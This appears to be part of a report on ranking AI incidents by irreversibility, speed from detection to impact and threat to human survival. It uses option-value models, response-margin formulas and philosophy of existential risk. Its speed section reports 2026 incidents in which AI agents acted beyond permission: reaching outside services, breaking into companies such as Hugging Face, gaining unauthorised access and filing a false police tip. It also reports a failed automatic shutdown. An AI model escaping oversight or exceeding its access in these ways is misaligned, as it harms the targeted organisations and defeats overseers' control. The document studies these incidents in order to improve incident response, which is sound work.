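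Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument as a model with two periods. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each period, but developing it in the first locks in development for the second. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what each use would be worth. Call those values *P* for preservation and *D* for development, and write E for the average over everything that might happen. Then:

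Option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

The first term is what the owner can expect from waiting to learn the values and then choosing the better use. The second is what the owner can expect from immediately choosing the use that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the values can still follow the original plan and will change it only to do better.

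Even an owner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average results should give something up to keep the option open. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, which is now known as the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested whether people behave as the theory recommends, and they report strong support for its prediction that people who expect more information later will commit themselves less now.

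Option value requires three conditions, which Sunstein takes from a later paper by Fisher. Future costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible.

### A worked example: releasing a model's weights

Suppose a company is considering publishing the weights of a model it has trained, so that anyone can download them. There is a 10% chance that criminals could use the model to do serious damage. If the company releases it now, it gains 100 if the model is safe and loses 500 if it isn't. If it first spends several months on tests that will settle the question, a safe model is worth only 80, because others will have caught up. If the tests show the model is dangerous, the company keeps it private and gains nothing. These numbers are invented.

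| Choice | Safe model (probability 0.9) | Dangerous model (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | +100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +80 | 0 | 72 |
| Release now, with withdrawal possible | +100 | −50 | 85 |

Waiting is worth 72, while releasing now is worth 40. By waiting, the company gives up 20 in nine cases out of ten, an average of 18, but avoids a loss of 500 in the tenth, an average saving of 50. A company that only compared releasing now with never releasing would release now, since 40 is better than nothing.

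The option value in Fisher's formula is also 50. If the company had to settle its plan today without learning anything more, the best plan for a later release would be worth 22 (0.9 × 80 minus 0.1 × 500). If the company can learn before deciding, waiting is worth 72, which is 50 more.

Now suppose the company could withdraw the model at a total loss of 50 if it proved dangerous. Releasing now would then be worth 85 and would be better than waiting. The model is as likely to be dangerous as before, but the company can act on what it learns after the release. Releasing now remains the better choice as long as the total loss from withdrawal is below 180. Above that, release is irreversible enough in this example to justify waiting.

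Irreversibility also changes how much risk the company should accept. If it can withdraw the model for 50, it should release the model immediately unless the chance of danger exceeds about 29%. If it can't withdraw the model, waiting is better once that chance exceeds about 4%.

### When waiting teaches too little

The company's tests always gave the right answer, but real tests may miss some dangers. Suppose the tests never reject a safe model but miss some dangerous ones, which the company then releases. Waiting would be better than releasing now only if the tests caught at least 36% of dangerous models. If they caught none, waiting would be worth 22, less than releasing now.

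Some information may be available only after an irreversible step. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the case where only an irreversible commitment produces information, and shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms, where researchers may not learn how an organism behaves in the wild until they release it.

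Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and some uses of the model may become apparent only when many people have tried it. A developer can learn about many of these uses first by offering access through its own servers, where it can observe how people use the model and withdraw access if necessary. This doesn't reveal everything that people could do by modifying the weights themselves.

Even when information arrives independently, the irreversibility effect does not always hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another. For a tiering scheme, the practical question is usually just whether the organisation expects to learn anything useful before it has to commit.

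### The objection that every loss is irreversible

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get those hours back. The destruction of a refrigerator is also irreversible, as is any death.

Whether an event counts as irreversible depends on how people describe it. A website outage can be called reversible because the site came back, or irreversible because customers can't get back the hour they lost. A test that accepted the second description would put every outage in the highest tier.

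For Sunstein, a change must be for the worse and large enough to matter before its permanence justifies extra precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but doesn't call for a special policy. US courts take a similar approach to preliminary injunctions, orders that stop an activity before a full trial. The person asking for one must show that irreparable harm is likely, and Sunstein stresses that the harm must also be serious. Some lower courts used to presume irreparable damage in environmental cases, until the Supreme Court rejected that presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

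Even after the seriousness threshold excludes trivial irreversible events, irreversibility still separates incidents that are equally serious at the outset. Two incidents might each take a city's hospitals offline, one by encrypting records that have good backups and the other by destroying records that have none. Both pass the threshold, but only the second would leave doctors without their patients' histories a year later.

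Where to set the threshold for severe harm is a value judgement that irreversibility cannot determine. An organisation that protects a single hospital would need a much lower threshold than OpenAI's.

### The objection that precautions are irreversible too

A precaution can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein gives the example of a country that accepts a different set of irreversible risks by building nuclear power stations to reduce carbon emissions. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, especially spending on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. If acting and waiting are both irreversible, a rule against irreversible choices forbids both.

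The same problem arises in AI incidents. If a company withdraws a diagnostic system that has made dangerous errors, it may lose the correct diagnoses the system would have made. An engineer who retrains a faulty model or overwrites its logs may destroy the only evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission lists overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples of changes to consider.

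When either choice could cause permanent losses, Sunstein compares how likely and how large the losses are on each side, so they need not cancel out. He concludes that the irreversible harms of climate change justify the cost of cutting emissions, even though a country cannot recover the money it spends.

The worked example already includes one permanent loss from caution, because the company that waits never recovers the 20 it loses by releasing late. A larger loss could change the answer, but waiting remains better as long as a late release of a safe model is worth more than about 44. The objection is therefore a reason to estimate the loss from delay, and it defeats the case for waiting only when that loss is large.

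Delaying a model to avoid irreversible harm may hurt people outside the company. Sunstein observes that genetic engineering carries irreversible risks but that poor countries are likely to benefit from it most, so waiting may hurt the people least able to bear the loss. This applies to AI too, for instance if a delayed model would have helped people who have no access to a doctor.

Flexibility can also be a weakness. Sunstein cites Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. An AI company might similarly commit to halting training when a monitor detects a specified event, because it expects to be under pressure to continue then. It would give up the option to continue in order to protect options it values more.

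### Leaked weights, one death and a released organism

If someone steals a model's weights and posts them online, nobody can reliably undo the release. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it again, and the developer can't count or delete the copies. The developer also can't monitor how people use those copies, add safeguards to them or shut them down, as it could when the model ran only on its own servers.

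A model leak is irreversible, but the harm from it is less certain. Criminals may never use the model, and if they do, people may be able to prevent or repair some of the damage. For example, if the model can find flaws in common software, developers can fix those flaws, which makes the leaked copy less useful to attackers, so the harm may shrink with time. Software patches would do much less against a model that gives useful help with biological weapons.

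Leaks also differ in how reversible they are. If a thief has copied the weights to one rented server and the police seize it within the hour, they may have recovered the only copy, although that would be hard to prove. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, recovery is hopeless. A responder who finds the first transfer should assume that the leak could soon become irreversible, because intervention can do the most good at that stage.

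Seriousness then decides whether the leak belongs in the highest tier. Leaking the weights of the most dangerous model in the world is clearly a top-tier incident, while leaking those of a small model no better than ones already available for free is not clearly one, even though neither set of weights can be recalled.

A single death is the clearest case of irreversibility. Suppose an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient dies. Nobody can undo the death or adequately compensate for it. But a death does not automatically outrank everything else, even in law. The EU rules allow up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents, but only two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. No harm is more permanent than death, so these deadlines do not depend on irreversibility alone.

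A company still shouldn't treat the death as routine. If 200 other hospitals use the same system, it may misread another scan tomorrow. The death is then evidence of a continuing danger to other patients, and the incident's priority should reflect the deaths that responders can still prevent.

A released organism differs from both cases because it can reproduce, so its release becomes harder to reverse over time. Researchers can dig up and burn a genetically modified plant while it is still in a fenced test plot, but removing it may be very expensive or impossible once it has spread across a region. Model weights spread only when a person or an AI agent copies them.

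Withdrawing an organism may not undo its effects either. Sunstein notes that modified crops can cause irreversible losses by making pests more resistant, and that this resistance could persist after farmers stop planting the crop. As with leaked weights, the permanence of a release does not establish how serious it is, since a harmless flower could spread forever without creating an emergency.

### Catastrophe and the chance of recovery

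*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes the largest risks by whether humanity could recover. It calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens around a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Nobody could learn from an existential mistake afterwards. The case for option value has the same basis, because information is useful only to someone who can still act on it.

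Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the role of recovery in a formula:

Existential probability (through catastrophe) = *p* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe related to AI, and *Q* is the probability that, if it happens, humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. So 1 − *Q* is the chance of no recovery after a catastrophe. If *p* were 2% and *Q* were 95% (invented figures), the existential probability, *p*(1 − *Q*), would be 0.1%. Halving either the chance of catastrophe or the chance of no recovery would halve that figure. Protecting food supplies and the knowledge needed to rebuild, for example, could reduce the chance of no recovery.

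The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it is correct for any values of *p* and *Q*, but it gives no evidence of what those values are. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate them. They add a second term for permanent outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control. Anyone who leaves this term out assumes that slow, irreversible harms have zero probability.

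They also warn against using *Q* alone to judge a safety measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in 19 of those 20. A new safeguard prevents ten of the recoverable catastrophes, and permanent loss still occurs in only one future. But the chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 95% to 90%, which makes the safeguard look harmful.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that civilisation's failure to recover from a disaster by a set date does not prove that it never will. They recommend reporting only that it had not recovered by that date. A claim of permanent loss needs a further argument about why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. Similarly, a forecast that gives recovery a low chance expresses uncertainty, and the loss may still turn out to be temporary.

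This standard is stricter than the European Commission's, and the two suit different purposes. A responder can reasonably call the damage to a ruined substation irreversible if repairs would take years, because people can't wait that long for electricity. A claim that an AI disaster would end humanity's prospects requires evidence of more than a long delay in recovery. Without that evidence, a planner can still say that recovery would probably take more than fifty years, which may be reason enough to put the risk in the highest tier.

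## Speed from detection to impact

The speed test concerns the time between detecting a problem and its impact. This time matters because people can prevent an irreversible harm only by acting before it happens. A shorter time usually calls for a faster response, but some harms arrive too soon for any response to stop them, and those need a different kind of priority.

### Lead time and response margin

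Lead time is the time from the detection of a problem to its harmful impact. Responders use up some of it confirming that the problem is real, deciding what to do and containing it. The response margin is whatever remains:

Response margin = lead time − (time to confirm + time to decide + time to contain)

If the margin is positive, responders can stop the harm with time to spare. If it is negative, the harm arrives before they finish.

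Suppose an AI agent at a water company starts giving a treatment plant the wrong settings at 09:00, and a monitor raises an alert at 09:40. If nobody intervenes, unsafe water will reach the first homes at 12:00 and the whole town by 18:00. The lead time from the alert to the first homes is 2 hours 20 minutes. Staff need 20 minutes to confirm that the readings are real, 30 minutes to reach a manager who can authorise closing the supply, and 40 minutes to close the valves. They finish at 11:10, which leaves a margin of 50 minutes.

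One ordinary setback can use up that margin. If the manager is on a flight and staff need an extra hour to find someone else with the authority, they close the last valve at 12:10, ten minutes after unsafe water reaches the first homes.

The 40 minutes between the first wrong setting and the alert are the detection delay, which comes before the lead time. The speed of spread is how quickly the harm grows once it has begun. Here, the unsafe water takes six hours to get from the first homes to the whole town. A harm can have a long lead time and still spread very fast. For example, a company has a week to cancel a faulty software update that will install itself next Friday, but the update may disable every computer within minutes of installation.

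### Risk velocity

Enterprise risk management, which ranks all of an organisation's risks together, has a related concept called risk velocity. Temple University's *Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Terminology* defines it as the speed at which a risk can materialise and affect an organisation. Organisations typically rate each risk by its likelihood and impact. COSO, a US body that publishes risk management guidance, notes that many enterprises also see value in rating how vulnerable they are and how quickly a risk sets in.

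Likelihood and impact may not be enough to rank risks, because they don't measure how soon a risk will take effect. In SouthState's *The Velocity of Risk*, a typical bank's framework gives the same rating to two lending risks: a new tax on foreign-owned companies, and falling demand at petrol stations with convenience stores. The tax caused an immediate shock to borrowers. The fall in demand will take years, so the bank has time to adjust its prices and lend less to those businesses. *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity* makes the same criticism of project planning, where people rank risks without much thought about how soon each will affect the business.

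Internal Auditor's *The Velocity of Risk* treats velocity as the most important dimension of risk, ahead of probability and size. This is hard to accept as a general rule. An insulting chatbot reply affects the user as soon as they read it, but it isn't serious enough to justify waking executives. Speed, like irreversibility, should put a risk in the highest tier only when the potential harm passes a threshold of seriousness. *Missing Aspects of the Risk* proposes that organisations consider duration as well as speed, which would partly overlap with the irreversibility test.

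Risk velocity and lead time differ in when the clock starts. SouthState measures from when the risk first appears. Protecht's *Risk Velocity*, from a company that sells risk-management software, distinguishes the time until a risk first occurs from the time between its root cause and its impact. In each case the clock starts whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Lead time also depends on how closely the organisation is watching:

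Lead time = time from start to impact − detection delay

The water company's lead time is three hours minus 40 minutes, or 2 hours 20 minutes. Better monitoring could lengthen it to at most three hours.

Velocity scales can also be too coarse for AI incidents. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* rates velocity as high if people will feel the impact less than three months after the event. An agent that does its damage in an hour would get the same rating as one that takes ten weeks, though the scale may suit a university planning its finances. It is more useful to compare the lead time with the organisation's own response time. The water company needs 90 minutes to respond, so any harm with a shorter lead time is too fast for it. Another company with automatic valves might handle the same harm easily.

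### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training contacted an outside service without permission. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown failed, and engineers stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

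The table applies that response time to harms with four hypothetical lead times. It also shows the margin if an automatic stop had worked within one minute.

| Time from detection to harm | Margin with a response of 2 h 33 min | Margin with an automatic stop in 1 min |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | −2 h 32 min 30 s | −30 s |
| 1 hour | −1 h 33 min | +59 min |
| 3 hours | +27 min | +2 h 59 min |
| 30 hours | +27 h 27 min | +29 h 59 min |

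The engineers stopped the run 2 hours and 33 minutes after the alert. That would have been too late for a harm that arrived one hour after the alert, but would have left more than a day to spare for one that arrived after thirty hours.

A gap of 30 hours between detection and impact is realistic. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July intrusion into Hugging Face with its expanded monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. But the replay tested only detection, and OpenAI already knew that the recordings contained an intrusion. The test does not show how long people would have taken to act on the alert.

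In the September incident, too, detection took much less time than stopping the run. The incident lasted at most about 168 minutes, and 150 of those came after the acknowledgement. Halving the detection delay would have saved about seven minutes, while halving the time after the acknowledgement would have saved 75. Business Today's account gives the 15 minutes to detection and the three minutes to acknowledgement but omits the time it took to stop the run, which makes the response look much faster than it was.

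The published timings don't show how the two and a half hours were divided among confirming, deciding and containing. The responder had only begun to review the alert at the three-minute mark, so confirmation must have taken some of the remaining time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI allows staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they used all 30, deciding and containing took the other two hours.

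### When no response is fast enough

While the margin is positive, a shorter lead time makes an incident more urgent. Responders with 27 hours to spare can finish another job first, but those with 27 minutes need to start almost immediately. Once the margin is negative, they can't prevent the harm however quickly they acknowledge the alert. If the person at OpenAI had acknowledged the September alert after one minute instead of three, they would have recovered only two of the 93 missing minutes in the one-hour case.

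A team should sometimes start with the incident that has the longer lead time, because it can't finish handling the other one before the harm occurs. Suppose two equally serious incidents reach a team at once, and each needs the whole team for 2 hours 33 minutes. One will cause harm in an hour and the other in three hours. If the team starts with the one-hour case, it will be too late for both, because it won't finish the second until more than five hours have passed. If it starts with the three-hour case, it will prevent that harm.

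That conclusion assumes that the team's estimates are right and that the one-hour harm happens all at once. Many harms keep growing, and a late response can still limit them. Suppose malicious software infects one computer an hour after detection, and the number of infected computers then doubles every ten minutes. A team that takes 2 hours 33 minutes to respond will be 93 minutes too late to save the first computer and will find about 630 infected. Responding ten minutes faster would still be too late to prevent all harm, but the team would find only about 315 infected.

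If the number of infected computers doubled only once a day, those ten minutes would make almost no difference. How fast an incident spreads therefore determines how urgent it remains after the first damage. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's agents carried out much of the July intrusion within 13 hours, so a response that began after the first damage might still have prevented some of the rest.

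If a severe harm would arrive all at once, before anyone could respond, its speed is a reason to rank it high among standing risks, because the useful work has to happen before an incident begins. An organisation can improve its monitoring to detect problems earlier, decide in advance who may stop which systems, and automate containment. The water company could install a valve that closes automatically when a reading leaves the safe range, which would take a few seconds instead of 90 minutes of staff work. If a harm gives no warning, the company can only prevent the cause or limit the damage, for instance by storing clean water.

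Government planners have begun to consider how much of incident response this affects. The NIST workshop report covered by MeriTalk says that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

Automatic containment also acts on false alarms. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. If a monitor had wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs, automatic containment would have stopped about 141 of them. That could be reasonable to prevent a severe harm with a lead time of minutes, but it is harder to justify when a person has a whole day to check the alert.

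### When detection takes weeks or months

Some AI incidents have lasted far longer than the one in September because nobody knew about them. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A faster response after discovery would not have shortened that delay.

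The tip did little harm, since it went to spam and never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, while the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because the tip itself deserves a low severity rating, but the long delay suggests that a similar test could have caused a worse harm without Anthropic noticing. If a detective had acted on the tip after a week, Anthropic would have discovered the tip 65 days too late to prevent that.

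In another incident, in April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip that contractors had been using models beyond their assigned work, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the improper access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Halving the detection delay would have shortened that model's exposure by about a week, compared with 45 minutes from halving the response time.

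The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a delay longer than 72 days. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access in January 2026, and the company did not discover it until August, more than six months later. Faster paging would have made almost no difference in any of these cases. The September incident, by contrast, was detected quickly but stopped slowly, so an organisation needs to measure both the time to detect an incident and the time to stop it before deciding which to improve.

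### What counts as detection

Lead time depends on what counts as detection, because a signal can exist long before anyone understands it. Metz and Stone report that a team at OpenAI had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI employees found traces of it in their logs on 18 or 19 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. If the May sighting counts as detection, the lead time was 46 days. If detection means finding evidence of the intrusion itself, the harm came first and the lead time was about minus seven days.

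*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the July break-in had not begun in May, so the May signals are better understood as evidence of a standing risk than as detection of the break-in, and the 46 days as time OpenAI could have spent preparing.

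Once an incident is under way, it makes most sense to start the clock when a monitor or a person first registers a signal that the organisation's rules require someone to check. An organisation could also start it when evidence enters a log, when a person reads a monitor's alert, or when that person is sure what the alert means. Counting from the log entry would treat a record nobody has read as a detection. Waiting until someone is sure would leave out the time to confirm, which the margin formula already subtracts.

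The margin is the gap between harm and containment, so moving the starting point doesn't change it as long as everything after that point counts as response time. In the one-hour case from September, the lead time is 60 minutes and the response time is 153 minutes if counted from the alert, or 57 and 150 minutes if counted from the acknowledgement. The margin is minus 93 minutes either way.

The choice of starting point matters when people compare published response times. A company that starts its clock when someone confirms the problem will report a faster response than one that starts at the alert, even if both stop their agents at the same moment. A reported response time therefore needs to state when the clock started and when it stopped.

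### Whose clock applies

The developer of an AI system and the people it harms may learn about an incident at different times. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, at least two days before OpenAI's employees found the clues in their logs. Hugging Face was already responding before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it.

Each organisation needs to time the incident separately because each can contain different parts of it. A developer can stop an agent, but the company under attack has to close its own accounts and check its own files. If only the victim can prevent the remaining harm, the developer's time to contain should include the time needed to warn the victim. A developer that stops its agent within minutes may still need to act urgently if the agent has left a stolen password on a public website.

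Victims who rely on the developer for a warning learn of an incident only after the developer has found it and notified them. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, because Anthropic took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell them. Legal reporting deadlines can shorten only the notification time, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't found.

Late notice can also make an investigation impossible. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that organisations typically keep certain logs for only 90 days. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Australia's health and social payments, of a breach 84 days after it occurred. An agency with 90-day logs would have six days to save the earliest evidence. The same article says that Google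 took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, by which time 90-day logs of the breaches would be gone.

Losing evidence is a separate harm with its own lead time. Copying the logs is still urgent even if the intrusion ended weeks ago and the agent no longer endangers anyone. That doesn't put the whole incident in the highest tier, because a responder can set a deadline for one task without giving every other task the same priority.

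### Whether a slow harm noticed late is a fast one

Suppose an AI system corrupts a few patient records at a hospital each day, and the hospital deletes each backup after 90 days. Staff can restore the records until the hospital deletes the last backup made before the errors began. The risk velocity is low, because the loss takes 90 days to become permanent. But if someone notices the errors on day 89, the lead time for saving that backup is only one day.

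This is as urgent for the responder as any equally serious harm that will become permanent tomorrow, because the 89 days that have passed give the hospital no extra time. If copying the backup takes two hours, the margin is still positive, and staff should copy it before they investigate what went wrong with the AI system.

For the planner, the harm at the hospital is still slow. A monthly check of the records would have found the errors by about day 30, leaving 60 days to act. If a harm takes only an hour from start to impact, no check can give more than an hour's warning. That harm may require an automatic stop, while the hospital mainly needs more frequent checks of its records. A list of standing risks should therefore record the time from start to impact separately from the current detection delay. If the list labeled both risks "fast", the hospital might spend money on an automatic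 shutdown when a monthly check would do.

Gradual harms also have no obvious moment of impact. The first wrong record and the first wrong treatment are both impacts of a kind, but the hospital can still repair most of the damage after either. Planners therefore have to choose where the lead time ends. For the highest tier, the relevant endpoint is when the harm becomes severe or irreversible, whichever comes first, because an earlier one would make almost every slow harm look as if it had already happened.

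## Threat to human survival

The survival test covers only extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, while the irreversibility and speed tests can apply to any serious harm.

### Where the definitions draw the line

Existential catastrophes include human extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. A worldwide disaster that humanity can recover from is a global catastrophe rather than an existential one, however much damage it does.

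Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable for humanity as a whole. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but it would not be existential.

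Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides existential risks into four classes. It uses "technological maturity" to mean a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
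- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value, and nobody can put it right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three classes of existential catastrophe: a world without humans, a world that can never recover civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation continues in a terrible form that nobody can change.

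Both philosophers distinguish existential catastrophes from other global catastrophes by their permanence, not by the number of deaths. A war that killed 99% of people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, while a dictatorship that killed very few would be existential if it lasted forever. An existential catastrophe can also be gradual, like the "whimpers" in Bostrom's 2002 list, in which the things people value slowly but irrevocably disappear.

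Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the human species, because our descendants might change themselves a great deal without that being a disaster. But this definition might not count it as extinction if intelligent machines replaced every living person. An emergency plan should therefore name human extinction explicitly, because the people relying on it would want it to cover their own deaths.

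Bostrom acknowledges that his last two classes depend on values. Two planners could agree that AI systems will make every important decision from some date onwards and people will live comfortably, yet disagree about whether this is a catastrophe. A company can apply the survival test most consistently to extinction and permanent collapse. For other permanent losses, it would have to write down in advance which outcomes count.

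Definitions also differ on when a catastrophe occurs. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define it by what eventually happens or by what people could expect at the time, and whether the loss is of potential or of expected value. Suppose someone publishes a model that raises the chance of extinction this century from 3% to 30%. The catastrophe happens on the day of publication if a large enough fall in the expected value of the future counts, but it may never happen if only the eventual outcome counts. The survival test depends on what an event could lead to, so publishing the model would meet it under either definition.

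*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets this bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so relegates planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor. The criticism matters less here because the survival test is not the only way into the highest tier. A disaster that killed a billion people would also qualify on severity.

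### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for treating extinction as a separate category comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people believe the reverse.

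Counting only the people alive today, he would be wrong. With a world population of about 8 billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one would kill another 80 million. The first difference is 99 times the second. His conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Killing everyone is worse than killing 99%, and both are worse than peace.
2. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and humanity could still have a very long future.
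3. That future could contain far more people than are alive now.
4. Their lives would usually be good, and would count as much as ours even though they don't exist yet.
5. The value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.

Parfit noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for about a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, more than a million times the present population. If these lives are counted along with the last 80 million deaths, the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying is far greater than the difference between no one dying and 99% dying.

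The premise about rebuilding is an empirical claim. If 80 million scattered survivors could never restore civilisation, the smaller war would also be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

The premise about people who don't exist yet is more controversial. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) replies to the philosopher Jeff McMahan by defending neutrality about creating extra people. She argues that, other things being equal, a world in which she does not have a third child is exactly as good as one in which she does. If this extends to whole generations, the 10<sup>16</sup> lives don't count in the comparison. Extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive, but it would be only slightly worse than the war that killed 99% of people.

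Another possible objection is that value does not keep adding up. Parfit observed that most people think extra lives add value only up to some limit in any one period. He rejected such a limit because the badness of suffering has none. If good lives stopped adding value while bad lives kept subtracting it, a vast population could be worse than nobody existing, even if only one person in ten billion had a life not worth living. But without a limit, an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided all such results but did not find one. Even with a limit for each period, much of his case about extinction would still hold, because a billion years contains many periods.

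Some reasons for treating extinction separately don't involve counting future people. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes searching for knowledge, building a better society and the lives of people's grandchildren. Extinction would end this project, while near-extinction would interrupt it. Someone who accepts Roberts's neutrality can still care whether the project continues.

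The public does not seem to share Parfit's view. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that they wanted to prevent extinction but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that allowed recovery. According to the British Psychological Society, one part of the research gave 1,251 members of the British public variations on Parfit's comparison, such as a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. This suggests that the judgement depends partly on what people have in mind, and with humans they may be thinking mainly of the individual victims.

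An organisation can write a tiering scheme without settling this dispute, since a disaster that kills 80% of humanity belongs in the highest tier on any of these views. The dispute matters in practice mainly when the chance of extinction is small, because the value of future lives then determines how much weight that chance should get.

### How severity scales blur the line

Most severity scales have no separate level for extinction. One example is a five-level scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group. The group's colleagues used it to rate risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,700 documented AI risks. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, rights and privacy.

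| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

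A rating of 5, the top level, does not show whether human survival is at stake. The level includes both a pandemic that kills two million people and one that kills everybody. It also includes a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths, because raters must use the highest level that any one kind of harm reaches. "Authoritarian lock-in", which could be one of Ord's unrecoverable dystopias, is at this level too.

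Other thresholds are much lower. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths would be level 4 on this scale, although its alternative of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be level 5. The threshold of more than 50 deaths in its compliance framework can be as low as level 3, so the same disaster could be catastrophic in one document and two levels lower in another. Some forecasters, by contrast, have reserved "catastrophe" for events that kill about 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity.

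A broad top level is reasonable for a scale that has to cover everything from an offensive chatbot reply to a world war, but using it in place of the survival test is a problem. An organisation could keep the five levels and separately record whether humanity could recover, which would also let it flag a permanent loss that kills few people.

### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) contains the most detailed ratings on this scale. The ratings come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries on the panel, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

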